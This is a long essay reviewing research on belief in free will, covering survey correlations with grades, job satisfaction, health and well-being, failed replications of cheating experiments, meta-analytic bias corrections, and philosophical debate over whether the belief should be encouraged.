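The link between belief in free will and grades remained after Feldman and colleagues accounted for age, gender, country of origin, self-control and people's views on whether intelligence and character can change. They say that belief in free will was a stronger predictor than self-control or views about change. It was the only one of the three that predicted both the course grade and the average, but self-control correlated slightly more strongly with the course grade (0.09), and views about change correlated slightly more strongly with the average (0.11).

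The team did not account for intelligence or earlier grades. The British Psychological Society points out that able and advantaged students may be more likely to believe in free will. That seems plausible, since students who have usually got what they worked for have good reason to think their choices matter.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose a company has 200 employees, half with a lot of say over their work and half with little. Having a say makes people more likely to be satisfied with their jobs and also to believe strongly in free will. The belief itself has no effect on satisfaction.

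| | Satisfied strong believers | Satisfied weak believers |
|---|---|---|
| A lot of say | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Little say | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 120 (67%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

Within each half of the company, strong and weak believers are equally satisfied. But a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would find that strong believers were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.17. Having a say is the third variable that produces this correlation. She could discover this by comparing people within each row, but only if she had asked them how much say they had.

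Reverse causation, in which satisfaction changes belief in free will, could produce the same bottom row. Suppose that 120 employees are satisfied and 80 are not, and that half of each group believes strongly in free will. Over the next year, 20 of the satisfied weak believers decide that they owe their success to their own choices and become strong believers. Now 80 of the 120 strong believers are satisfied, as are 40 of the 80 weak believers, which matches the bottom row.

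The remaining explanation is that the belief really does make people more satisfied, which could give the same figures again.

### Does it help to measure the belief first?

Researchers often try to rule out reverse causation by measuring the belief first and the outcome later. Feldman, Farh and Wong did this in *Agency Beliefs Over Time and Across Cultures*, with 252 Taiwanese estate agents over three months and 137 American online workers over six months. People who believed more strongly in free will were more satisfied with their jobs. Among the Americans, the correlation was 0.31 both at the start and six months later, and at the start it remained after the team controlled for locus of control, self-esteem, self-efficacy and self-control.

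Measuring belief in free will before satisfaction does not show that the belief increases satisfaction, because people who are satisfied later were often already satisfied at the start. Among the estate agents, belief in free will had a correlation of 0.36 with satisfaction at the start and 0.19 with satisfaction three months later. Satisfaction at the start had a correlation of 0.43 with satisfaction at the end. If the belief predicted later satisfaction only because it went with earlier satisfaction, we would expect a correlation of 0.36 × 0.43 ≈ 0.15, which is most of the observed 0.19. Once we account for satisfaction at the start, the correlation between the belief and later satisfaction falls to about 0.04.

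The belief may still have an effect. If an agent has held it for twenty years, it may have made her more satisfied long before the study began. But the three-month delay gives us little reason to prefer that explanation to the others.

The team also found the same link in survey data from 14,062 employees in 16 countries. According to Quartz's *To be more satisfied at work, start believing in your free will*, the link was stronger in Mexico, where people widely value free will, than in Japan. Quartz says the survey measured a sense of freedom, which may be closer to how much control people feel they have over their own lives than to a general belief about human choice.

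### Health

St Quinton and Crescioni (2024) found the strongest correlations in *Free to be Healthy?*, which reports four online studies with 1,172 people in total, mostly in their early twenties. In the first, 297 people rated how often they had done various things over the past four weeks, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). In the next two, the researchers measured people's beliefs and asked them the same questions four weeks later. The table shows how the answers correlated with belief in free will.

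| Behaviour | Study 1 (297 people) | Study 2 (249 people) | Study 3 (262 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Low-fat diet | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Drinking too much alcohol | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Smoking | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| Unhealthy snacks | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

All of these figures are statistically significant except the first one for snacks. In the third study, which St Quinton and Crescioni preregistered, belief in free will predicted all six behaviours even after they accounted for self-efficacy, views about whether people can change, and whether people thought their health depended on themselves, on others or on chance.

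The correlations with exercise are so high that they are hard to accept without an independent replication. A correlation of 0.63 means that people's answers to five statements such as "People always have the ability to do otherwise" account for 39% of the differences in how much they exercise. It would be strange if a general opinion about humanity predicted exercise much better than people's confidence in their own abilities (self-efficacy), which had a correlation of only 0.28 with exercise in Study 3.

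The studies relied entirely on self-reports, and someone who likes to think of herself as disciplined may exaggerate both her exercise and her belief in free will. St Quinton and Crescioni also suggest that causation may run the other way. People who look after themselves may be glad to take responsibility for their good health, while smokers and heavy drinkers may prefer to think they have no choice. Measuring behaviour four weeks later does not rule this out, because the researchers did not account for how people were behaving at the start.

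In the fourth study, people with a stronger belief in free will had a more positive attitude to exercise and felt more in control of whether they exercised. Their attitude and sense of control fully explained the link between the belief and their intention to exercise. A similar result for well-being has become the main objection to this line of research.

### Feeling in control of one's own life

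*Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, a review, links belief in free will to greater life satisfaction and less stress. Gooding, Callan and Hughes (2018), in *The Association Between Believing in Free Will and Subjective Well-Being*, suspected that this had more to do with a sense of personal control. They asked 284 Americans how strongly they believed in free will and how much they felt that they, rather than other people, shaped their lives.

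Belief in free will correlated with life satisfaction at 0.25, and belief in personal control did so at 0.51. The two beliefs correlated with each other at 0.43. If belief in free will were linked to satisfaction only through personal control, its correlation with satisfaction would be 0.43 × 0.51 ≈ 0.22, close to the observed 0.25. When the team put both beliefs into the same analysis, only personal control predicted satisfaction, and the same was true of stress.

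The researchers had measured belief in free will with a single slider, and imprecise measurement can make a factor look less important than it is when compared with one measured more precisely. They repeated the analysis assuming that the slider was quite unreliable, and got the same result.

Their second study followed 88 students and staff at the University of Essex for two weeks. Each evening, people rated how stressed and depressed they had felt that day, how strongly they had believed they had free will, and how much control and choice they had. People were less stressed and less depressed on days when they felt they had more free will, but again this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for control and choice.

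Gooding and colleagues conclude that personal control confounds the link between belief in free will and happiness. But they would have found the same numbers if believing in free will made people feel more in control, and feeling in control made them happier. Personal control would then be how the belief works, and adjusting for it would hide a real effect. Feldman and colleagues interpret their own results this way. They found that people's sense of autonomy at work explained the link between the belief and job satisfaction, and treated autonomy as part of the process. Only an experiment that changes people's belief in free will without changing their sense of control, or the reverse, could show which interpretation is right.

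On Gooding's reading, someone with a violent partner or debts she can't pay may need more control over her life to be happier, and a stronger belief in free will would not give her that control.

*People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a study in which Kathi Diel and colleagues messaged 429 Germans five times a day for six days to ask whether they felt good or bad. Each extra point of belief in free will, on a seven-point scale, went with 15% higher odds of feeling good. People felt good about 79% of the time, so an extra point would take a typical person to about 81%. In a second sample of 952 people in five European countries, those with a stronger belief also reported being happier on the days after their national football team had played.

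Diel's team controlled for self-control, life satisfaction, religion and politics in the German study, but not for personal control, so Gooding's objection still applies. They also ran an experiment in which 1,053 people read that free will does or does not exist, then described personal experiences that fitted what they had read. Those who read that it exists reported having felt much better (5.20 against 3.25 out of 7). But participants were rating how they had felt after the experiences they described, so the ratings may show only that the two groups chose different kinds of memories. Seto and Hicks's studies of the true self had a similar weakness.

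People can also score low on a free will questionnaire for different reasons. A philosopher who has rejected free will after years of thought may still feel in control of her life, while someone else may score low because she feels trapped. *The Life Of A Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful And Satisfactory* reports that convinced sceptics, who think free will is incompatible with determinism, found their lives as meaningful and satisfying as people with a stronger belief in free will did.

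### Are believers nicer people?

Crone and Levy found that believers in free will do not behave better than other people, though they had set out to learn why believers do. In the four studies of *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, 921 Americans could share money with a charity. In the first study, they could give away some of a ten-cent bonus, and 48% gave nothing. In the others, they chose among ways to divide money between themselves and a charity they had picked. The last two studies offered larger sums but paid only one person, drawn at random.

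The last three studies also tested honesty. People rolled a die in private and reported the number, which determined their bonus. Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but if people who doubted free will cheated more, they would report higher-paying numbers on average.

Across the studies, people who believed more strongly in free will were no more generous (a correlation of −0.06, margin of error −0.12 to 0.01) and no more honest (−0.03 with cheating, −0.11 to 0.04). A second questionnaire gave almost the same results. By contrast, people who said being caring and fair was central to who they were gave more (0.17) and cheated less (−0.16). So the tests could detect a modest link between character and conduct, even though a single die roll is a crude measure of honesty. Dualists also cheated slightly less but were no more generous.

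This is better evidence than Genschow's studies, which found a weak link between the belief and helping but mostly asked people what they would do. Crone and Levy point out that their participants acted in private, where nobody would ask them to justify themselves. Doubting free will might matter more when people need an excuse that others will accept.

The belief does predict how people judge others. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* surveyed 8,917 people about ten minor wrongs, such as keeping extra change or driving off after denting a parked car. For each standard deviation increase in belief in free will, people thought the wrongdoers deserved 0.11 points more punishment on a seven-point scale, after the researchers accounted for age, gender, religion and politics. The importance of religion in a person's life was a stronger predictor (0.18 points).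 The link may also run the other way, with the wish to punish strengthening the belief. Together, this survey and Crone and Levy's studies suggest that strong believers judge a person who keeps extra change more harshly but are no less likely to lie for a bonus themselves.

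## What do the experiments show when they are put together, and why do they conflict?

Experiments can show whether a change in belief changes conduct, which surveys cannot, but their results conflict. Some found large effects after participants read a page, and others found none. In Brussels, people who had read that free will is an illusion gave fewer electric shocks, although the researchers had expected them to give more. Genschow's group combined the experiments to see whether there was any effect overall.

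The studies measured outcomes ranging from brain waves to gratitude, so an average across all of them would mean little. The group therefore first applied the p-curve, a method that doesn't require averaging, to all the outcomes together. Then they averaged the experiments on antisocial and helpful behaviour. Finally, they looked separately at cheating, conformity and punishment, the only specific outcomes with at least five experiments each. They stopped collecting studies in August 2019, so the Many Labs replication and several other large experiments came too late for the main analysis.

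### The p-curve

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. In that case all *p*-values are equally likely, so about a fifth of the significant ones, which lie below 0.05, should be below 0.01 and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. Real effects produce more very small values. If every experiment had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, about 54% of the significant *p*-values would be below 0.01 and only 7% or 8% between 0.04 and 0.05.

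Researchers collect only the significant results and check whether their *p*-values cluster near zero. It doesn't matter how many of the other results stayed unpublished, because the check doesn't use them. If the *p*-values do cluster near zero, at least one of the effects is probably real, but it could be the only real one among fifty.

Genschow's group analysed 49 experiments that had found a significant effect on behaviour, attitudes or thinking. They ran one test on all the *p*-values and a stricter one on those below 0.025. A set passes if both results are below 0.10, or if the stricter test's result is below 0.05. The first result was below 0.001 and the stricter one was 0.084, so the set passed narrowly. But the curve of *p*-values looked almost flat, and when the group removed the experiment with the smallest *p*-value, the stricter test gave 0.128 and the set failed. That experiment,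 published by Ching and Xu in 2018, tested how explaining gender in terms of the brain affects prejudice against transgender people. Explaining gender this way is quite different from telling people that they have no free will.

Some papers report several relevant tests. When the group repeated the analysis using the second test from each of these papers instead of the first, the evidence was stronger and held up without the best result. When they kept only the 23 results from experiments where the message had clearly changed people's beliefs, the set failed the test, although these experiments should show the clearest effects if belief is what matters. They also found no evidence that real effects were absent, so the p-curve does not settle the question.

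Statisticians disagree about whether anyone should use *p*-curve. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) recommend against it in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*. They object that a single *p*-value just under 0.05 can cancel out several very strong results. They also show that the overall evidence can get weaker when one study's result gets stronger. They cite research showing that the conclusion can depend on which *p*-value researchers take from a study that reports several, as it did here.

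In *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025), one of the method's inventors, replies that these things can happen but rarely matter. When he made every *p*-value in his simulated sets slightly stronger, the overall result got weaker less than 3% of the time. He adds that the p-curve software shows users how the result changes when they leave out the most extreme values. Genschow's group ran a check of this kind, and their main result failed it. So the evidence looks weak even if Simonsohn is right about the method.

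### Small studies with large effects

Small-study bias, in which small studies get published mainly when they find large effects, makes published effects larger as studies get smaller.

Researchers use Egger's test to look for this pattern. They fit a straight line through the results of all the studies:

effect size = *a* + *b* × standard error

For two groups of *n* people, the standard error is about √(2/*n*), which is 0.37 with 15 people per group and 0.06 with 490. If *b* is clearly above zero, the less precise studies report larger effects. *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020) gives the original version, in which researchers first divide each effect by its standard error. This is the same line rearranged.

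The line also provides a way to correct for the bias. The number *a* is the effect we would expect from a study so large that its standard error was zero, and so presumably free of small-study bias. Using *a* as the corrected estimate is called PET, the precision-effect test. PEESE, the precision-effect estimate with standard error, works the same way but uses the square of the standard error:

effect size = *a* + *b* × (standard error)²

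The squared version assumes that large studies of a real effect suffer little bias, because most of them will be significant anyway.

PET tends to underestimate the effect when there is one, and PEESE tends to overestimate it when there is none. Researchers therefore often use PET to decide whether there is an effect, and report the PEESE estimate only if there is. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) describes this procedure. Genschow's group reported both estimates.

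### The effects on behaviour

In the table of results, a positive number means that people did more of something after a message against free will. In the first row, the group counted reduced helping as antisocial behaviour, along with cheating, prejudice, envy and blaming victims.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | Margin of error | Published experiments | Unpublished experiments | After PET or PEESE |
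|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.10 | 0 |

Only the average for antisocial behaviour is significant, and it comes mainly from small studies. Egger's test gave a slope (*b*) of 3.01, which means that an experiment with 15 people per group would report an effect about 0.9 larger than one with 490 per group. This is close to the observed gap between the first cheating experiment (0.88) and the largest attempt to repeat it (−0.07). Both corrections reduced the average to zero, and the unpublished experiments alone did not show a significant effect.

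The high number of significant results is another sign of publication bias. Of the 12 already published experiments on antisocial or helpful behaviour in the group's list, ten had reported a significant effect. If the true effect were 0.33 and each condition had 30 people, we would expect only about a quarter of such experiments to find one. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) lists an excess of significant results as evidence of publication bias, separate from the link between effect size and sample size.

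If the messages work by changing belief in free will, they should affect behaviour most in the experiments where belief clearly changed. But the average effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.30 in those experiments and 0.37 in the rest. For cheating, the comparison seems to favour the theory (0.94 against 0.02), but three of the four results behind the 0.94 come from Vohs and Schooler's 2008 paper. For conformity, the effect was smaller in the experiments where belief clearly changed (0.10 against 0.49).

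When the group later added the Many Labs data as a check, the averages fell to 0.29 for antisocial behaviour and 0.27 for cheating, and the corrected figures were still zero. The group acknowledges that these findings call some of its members' earlier claims into question.

### How far to trust the corrections

A corrected estimate of zero does not prove that the real effect is zero. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* points out that Egger's test detects only a link between effect size and precision, not publication bias itself. The test can also miss bias, or indicate bias where there is none, when the studies differ a lot from one another.

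Small studies may also find larger effects because of where they took place. Many of the small experiments on free will took place in laboratories, and the largest ones took place online. If people take the situation more seriously in a laboratory, the small studies could be right and the correction would remove a real effect. The messages lowered belief in free will about as much online (0.26) as in laboratories (0.29), so online readers seem to take in the argument, but they may still behave differently from people in a laboratory when they get a chance to cheat.

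PET and PEESE have a problem when many studies are small. The standard error of *d* depends partly on *d* itself, so larger effects have slightly larger standard errors even if nobody has hidden any results. *PET PEESE performance* describes a dispute about how much this matters. In simulations with many small studies, Simonsohn found that both methods could be badly biased even without publication bias, and argued that psychologists should not use them. Joe Hilgard replied that simple changes would make them work better.

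The corrections probably also went too far. Genschow's group reports 0.00 for all four outcomes with both methods, probably because it records an effect as zero whenever a correction reverses its direction. R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses* recommends the same rule and explains that corrections can overshoot when researchers have used questionable practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Genschow's group also warns that it had too few experiments on cheating, conformity and punishment to rely on the corrections for those outcomes.

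Still, the same corrections left the fall in belief in free will as large as before (0.33 with PET and 0.31 with PEESE). The gap between published and unpublished experiments also points to bias, and measuring that gap does not require fitting a line.

### How many people an experiment would need

The average effect of 0.33 on antisocial behaviour is suspicious even without any test for bias, because the same messages lower belief in free will by only 0.29. If the messages change behaviour through that belief, their effect on behaviour should be much smaller than their effect on belief, since many other things influence whether a person cheats. Genschow's group cites Webb and Sheeran's finding that programmes designed to change behaviour affect it about half as much as they affect people's intentions. An intention to do something is much closer to doing it than a general belief about free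 will is.

Suppose that lowering a person's belief in free will by one standard deviation makes her behave 0.2 standard deviations worse. An ordinary message, which lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations, should then worsen behaviour by 0.29 × 0.2 = 0.058 standard deviations.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each of two groups. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an effect of size 0.058, they need 15.7/0.058² ≈ 4,700 people in each group.

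Nadelhoffer and colleagues similarly estimated that researchers would need more than 1,500 people per group to detect a fall of 0.10 in belief itself. The formula gives 1,570.

The same formula gives the smallest effect that an experiment can reliably detect. With 15 people per group, as in the first cheating experiment, that is √(15.7/15) ≈ 1.02, or about 1.06 after adjusting for the small sample. This is about 18 times the effect we expect.

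This calculation assumes that the message affects behaviour only by changing belief in free will, that the effect is proportional to the change in belief, and that belief stays low until the researchers measure behaviour. It also assumes that they measure behaviour accurately. With a crude measure, such as one roll of a die, the effect will look even smaller and they will need more people.

The slope of 0.2 is a guess. It is on the high side for moral behaviour, since Crone and Levy found correlations close to zero between belief in free will and both generosity and honesty. The table shows how much the answer depends on the slope and on how much the message changes belief.

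| Fall in belief | Slope | Expected effect on behaviour | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 18,700 |
| 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 4,700 |
| 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 750 |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 800 |

Reliably detecting the expected effect of 0.058 would take about 4,700 people per group, and none of the experiments on cheating, helping or self-control came close to that. The largest cheating experiment had 491 per group, which gave it about a 15% chance of detecting the effect. The meta-analysis is also too imprecise, because its estimate for antisocial behaviour has a margin of error of ±0.22, nearly four times the expected effect.

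### Were the first results false positives?

Genschow's group thinks publication bias is a likely reason for the conflict and many of the early findings may be false positives. The power calculation supports this. If the true effect is 0.058, an experiment with 15 people per group has about a 5% chance of a significant result, hardly more than if the message did nothing. With groups that small, a difference must be at least 0.75 to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true effect by about thirteen times or more. Roughly a third of the significant results would also point in the wrong direction.

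This would explain why the early effects were so large, why they shrank in bigger samples, and why an occasional study, like the one in Brussels, found the reverse. This explanation would hold whether the messages have a tiny effect or none, and the failed replications don't show which is the case.

### Weak messages and separate morals

The messages may also fail because they don't change belief enough. Genschow's group points to psychological research suggesting that people act on an attitude mainly when they hold it firmly. Reading a page is unlikely to change a firm belief in free will, and anyone it does persuade probably holds the new belief only weakly. They may not act on it, and it may fade before the researchers measure their behaviour.

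The messages could also change other beliefs in ways that hide the effect of doubting free will on behaviour. For example, a message might make someone more selfish by making her doubt free will, but also make her too fatalistic and passive to cheat.

These explanations are reasonable, but two results are hard to reconcile with them. The experiments in which belief clearly changed did not show larger effects on antisocial behaviour. Katzir and Genschow produced a 0.70 difference in belief between groups but found no clear effect on self-control. However, they had only about 100 people per group, so a slope of 0.2 would have produced a significant result less than one time in five. Genschow's group suggests that hearing the same message many times, as people do outside the laboratory, might affect them more than reading it once.

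Another possibility is that people's morals do not depend on their beliefs about free will. A woman may think cheating is wrong because it is unfair to others, or because her parents taught her that it is. If a scientist persuades her that nobody has free will, she has no reason to change her mind about cheating.

A stronger message should change behaviour if the messages are too weak, but even a very strong one should not if people's morals are separate from their beliefs about free will. Researchers could also ask people beforehand whether they think right and wrong depend on free will, then see whether the message affects only those who say yes.

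### Different laboratories

Researchers who failed to find an effect may have used different procedures from those who found one. For example, Vohs and Schooler used an unpublished cover story about two separate studies. Experimenters may also have differed in how hard they worked to make participants take the task seriously. Genschow's group suggests that researchers who have found effects should look for the differences in procedure that matter.

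Researchers' expectations may also influence the results. An experimenter who knows which passage a student has read might unintentionally treat her slightly differently. Scientists prevent this by keeping the experimenter "blind", meaning unaware of which group each person is in. Online experiments avoid the problem because no experimenter is present. Genschow's group wanted to compare blind and non-blind experiments, but could find out whether the experimenter was blind in only seven of the laboratory studies, three of which were their own.

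We cannot tell whether laboratories that found effects had better methods or more influence over their participants. The expert-reviewed version of the cheating experiment in Many Labs 5 was a good test of the first explanation, and it found no effect. To test the second explanation, researchers could repeat one of the early laboratory experiments and tell only half of the experimenters which message each participant read.

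### What a failed prediction proves

*Implications of the TASI taxonomy* is a paper about how to interpret all these failures. It uses a framework by the psychologist David Trafimow, who points out that nobody can test a theory without making other assumptions. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* (2023) applies his four types of assumption, whose initials spell TASI, to experiments on free will:

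- **Theoretical assumptions** are the claims researchers want to test, such as that people who doubt free will cheat more.
- **Auxiliary assumptions** connect these claims to what happens in the experiment. For example, researchers assume that Crick's page lowers belief in free will, that the questionnaire measures that belief, and that someone who doesn't press the space bar is cheating.
- **Statistical assumptions** concern how researchers summarise the data, for example by comparing the averages of two groups.
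- **Inferential assumptions** allow researchers to draw conclusions about people in general from the people they tested.

Researchers need all four types of assumption to predict that one group will cheat more than the other. If the prediction fails for a reason other than chance, at least one assumption is false, but the result does not show which. In Nadelhoffer's second study, for example, the false assumption was an auxiliary one, that Crick's page lowers belief in free will.

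Statistical assumptions can also fail, less obviously, when a message affects only a few people. Suppose a message against free will makes ten people in a group of 100 take $8 more than they earned and has no effect on the other 90. The average amount taken rises by 80 cents, so researchers who look only at the average might conclude that doubting free will makes people in general a little less honest, when it makes a few people much less honest.

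The assumptions needed to generalize from these studies are shaky too. The paper reports no study of free will beliefs that drew its participants at random from a population, and many of the studies used students. People in other countries may understand free will differently.

The paper's defense of the theoretical assumption is less convincing. It relies on surveys that link belief in free will to how people judge and punish others. The causation may run the other way, and the links concern how people judge others rather than how they behave themselves.

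A result that matches the prediction can also have more than one explanation. In one of the conformity experiments, Alquist and colleagues showed participants made-up ratings of paintings, then asked them to rate the paintings themselves. Those who had read messages against free will gave ratings closer to the made-up ones. They may have become more conformist, or they may not have cared much about the paintings.

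### What would refute the theory?

Researchers who want to keep the theory can always blame a failure on the message, the questionnaire or the sample. This is fair if they can test that explanation. For example, if they say the text was too hard to understand, they can give people an easier one, as Many Labs 5 did. But it is unfair to mention the difficulty only after a failure, since the students in the original, successful experiment read the same text.

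A fair test would need a message that lowers belief in free will by about 0.70 standard deviations and has little effect on beliefs about fate or the soul. The researchers would use a separate group to check that this drop in belief lasts until the end of the task. They would tell participants that the reading and the task belong to different studies, so that they do not guess the purpose.

Researchers would also need to know that their task can detect a change in honesty. They could test this by adding a group with a higher risk of getting caught. If that group didn't cheat less, the task would be a poor measure of cheating, and the experiment could not count against the theory.

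With 800 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.10 in each direction. If the slope is 0.2, the message should increase cheating by 0.14, so a result close to zero would be strong evidence against a slope that large. Supporters and critics of the theory could agree on the 0.14 prediction before collecting data, then run the experiment together in several countries. That would make it harder for either side to explain the result away.

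Supporters could still say that the slope is smaller, perhaps 0.05. A single experiment could hardly rule that out, but with that slope, even people who lost a full standard deviation of belief would behave only 0.05 standard deviations worse. Supporters could also say that only beliefs held for years affect conduct. To test this, researchers would have to change people's beliefs for months and follow their behaviour. An hour-long experiment provides little evidence either way.

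## Should people be encouraged to believe in free will?

Although no study has changed people's beliefs about free will for months at a time and tracked their behavior, scientists and philosophers have been advising the public about it for years. Some want people to keep believing in free will even if it is an illusion. Others think people would treat one another better without the belief. They disagree partly about facts that experiments can test, and partly about whether it is right to protect a belief because it does good.

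### Useful, true and worth spreading

One can claim that belief in free will is useful, that it is true, or that its usefulness is a reason to hold or spread it. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a doctor may know that sugar pills make some patients feel better but still refuse to tell anyone that the pills contain a drug.

Usefulness is hardly evidence of truth. Suppose a woman thinks free will is as likely to exist as not. She then learns that believing in it makes people more honest, a result she would have given a 60% chance whether or not free will exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, now puts the probability that free will exists at:

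(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5

So the news should not change her mind. It would be evidence for free will only if the belief were more likely to make people honest if free will existed than if it did not. It is hard to see why that would be so, since people respond to what they read and believe whether or not it is correct.

In *Free Will: Reality and Perception*, the psychologist Joachim Krueger (2026) accuses some defenders of free will of reasoning backwards. True beliefs tend to be useful because they guide action better, but this does not mean that useful beliefs are true.

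### Smilansky's case for the illusion

The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks that libertarian free will does not exist, but that most people should go on believing in it. In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (2025), he argues that compatibilists and sceptics are each partly right.

Smilansky's example for the compatibilist side, in *The Reality of Free Will* (2024), is a junior manager who keeps parking in spaces reserved for disabled colleagues. The manager understands the rule and has no compulsion to break it. If he blames determinism, a colleague can ask what is stopping him from moving the car, and he has no good answer. Smilansky thinks the manager deserves blame and perhaps a fine. But Smilansky also describes a criminal whose long sentence ruins his life. The man was sane and knew what he was doing, so compatibilists would say he deserves the sentence. Smilansky thinks the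 punishment is partly unjust because the man didn't choose the influences that made him a criminal.

Smilansky thinks compatibilism justifies holding people responsible, but only in a shallow way. He doubts that many people could accept this and still take responsibility seriously. He says philosophy teachers often find that students who give up libertarian free will immediately conclude that nobody is responsible for anything. He concludes that the illusion of libertarian free will protects morality, gratitude and self-respect, and that society should keep it or at least leave it alone. He admits that this is somewhat demeaning.

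Thomas Clark, who writes for the website Naturalism.Org, objects in *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* (2005) that Smilansky judges compatibilism by an impossible standard. Clark argues that if nobody could have made themselves from scratch, it is not unjust that a criminal didn't. Smilansky thinks the lack of something impossible can still matter. He may be right, since people can reasonably mind that they will die even if living forever is impossible. But the fact that people regret a limit doesn't show that they need to be deceived about it.

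The case for deception depends on the empirical premise that life would go badly if most people stopped believing in free will. In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble* (2024), Smilansky gives one reason to expect this. Someone tempted to lie on a tax return could reflect that afterward he will be able to say he could not have done otherwise. Knowing he will have this excuse makes the temptation harder to resist.

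The cheating experiments come close to testing this, because students encountered the excuse shortly before they had a chance to cheat. In the large replications, they did not cheat more, but their beliefs had barely changed. Smilansky does not rely on these experiments. He fears what would happen if whole societies gave up the belief, which no laboratory can test. He argues that trying this would be a reckless gamble because no society has done it before.

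Calvinists are a possible exception to Smilansky's warning, since they believed that God had settled everyone's fate in advance. Smilansky replies that they held one another strictly responsible, so they probably had not given up belief in free will in practice. But if people can deny free will in theory and keep a strict moral code, publicising the denial may be much less dangerous than he fears.

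### Dennett's warning and Schooler's second thoughts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also warned scientists against telling people that free will is an illusion, but because he was a compatibilist who thought that people do have free will. In *Erasmus* (2012), his essay on receiving the Erasmus Prize, he pointed out that folk tales teach children to guard against smooth talkers who want to manipulate them. If scientists tell people that they are already puppets, people may stop defending themselves.

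Dennett described a thought experiment in which a surgeon implants a device in a patient's brain to treat a compulsion, then falsely tells him that it lets her team control his every decision. The patient believes her, stops trying to restrain himself and ends up in trouble with the law. Dennett thought that neuroscientists who tell everyone that free will is an illusion risk doing the same on a larger scale. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Dennett tries to save free will, fails* (2015), he called them "mischievous" and "irresponsible", and cited Vohs and Schooler's experiment as support.

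That support has largely gone, and the thought experiment can't replace it, because Dennett decided how the patient would behave. The surgeon also tells her patient that other people are controlling him, which is much more disturbing than determinism. Most people think manipulation takes away free will but prediction does not. Dennett could still be right that the scientists are mistaken about free will, since that claim doesn't depend on whether students cheat.

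Vohs and Schooler wrote in 2008 that if deterministic messages make people behave unethically, it becomes "imperative" to find ways of insulating the public from them. Replications have not confirmed that the messages have this effect.

Schooler later took a milder position in *Does Belief in Free Will Make Us Better People?*, an essay for Big Questions Online. He acknowledged that the effects are generally modest, that some studies had found none, and that many people who reject free will have high moral standards. He suggested that people who cannot decide whether free will exists might reasonably consider the belief's usefulness, and he no longer spoke of protecting the public.

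### Would people be kinder without it?

Other philosophers, including the free will sceptics Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, think giving up the belief would be bearable, and probably good for us. Pereboom would still have us tell a wrongdoer that what he did was wrong, protest if he does it again, encourage him to change and, if necessary, end our friendship with him. He and Caruso compare imprisoning dangerous criminals to quarantine. A state may isolate someone with a deadly infection to protect others, but should not make him suffer more than safety requires, and should try to cure him.

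Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, who study the psychology and neuroscience of decisions, predicted in 2004 that as people learned how the brain produces behaviour, they would lose faith in free will and stop wanting criminals to suffer for its own sake. They expected people to still support punishment that prevents crime.

The weakest premise in the case against encouraging belief in free will is that losing the belief makes people less vengeful. Shariff's two small experiments supported this, but the meta-analysis found no reliable effect on punishment. If Cory Clark is right that the wish to punish leads people to believe in free will, arguing against the belief may not weaken that wish.

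The failed replications therefore weaken the arguments of both sides. If reading a page by Crick hardly affects what people do, it is unlikely to make them either less moral or more merciful. There is better support for the claim that life without belief in free will would be bearable, since convinced sceptics report lives as meaningful as other people's. However, few people become convinced sceptics, and those who do may be unusually well suited to living without the belief.

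Pereboom's moral argument doesn't depend on the psychological premise. If wrongdoers do not deserve to suffer, legislators have a reason to abolish punishments whose only purpose is to make them suffer, even if most voters still believe in free will. Smilansky agrees that many punishments, especially in the United States, are needlessly cruel, but thinks we can reform them without denying responsibility.

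He also thinks that a system without desert would defeat itself. If no prisoner deserves to be there, the state owes every prisoner compensation in the form of very comfortable conditions, which he calls "funishment". But comfortable prisons would deter fewer people from crime, so the state would lock up more people who do not deserve it. This argument depends on the empirical premise that harsh conditions deter crime much better than the loss of freedom alone, which the experiments on free will cannot test.

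Smilansky also worries that if the aim is only to prevent harm, as in the quarantine model, a state might detain someone who has done nothing, or never release him. The idea that only the guilty deserve punishment protects the innocent and limits how long a sentence can be. Caruso answers that people have a right not to be detained unless they are a serious danger, and that even then the state must use the least restrictive means that will work. A government that overestimates danger could still abuse this rule.

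### Does the message teach fatalism?

Crick's page includes the claim that "our choices have already been predetermined for us, and we cannot change that". A reader could easily mistake this for fatalism and conclude that deciding carefully makes no difference.

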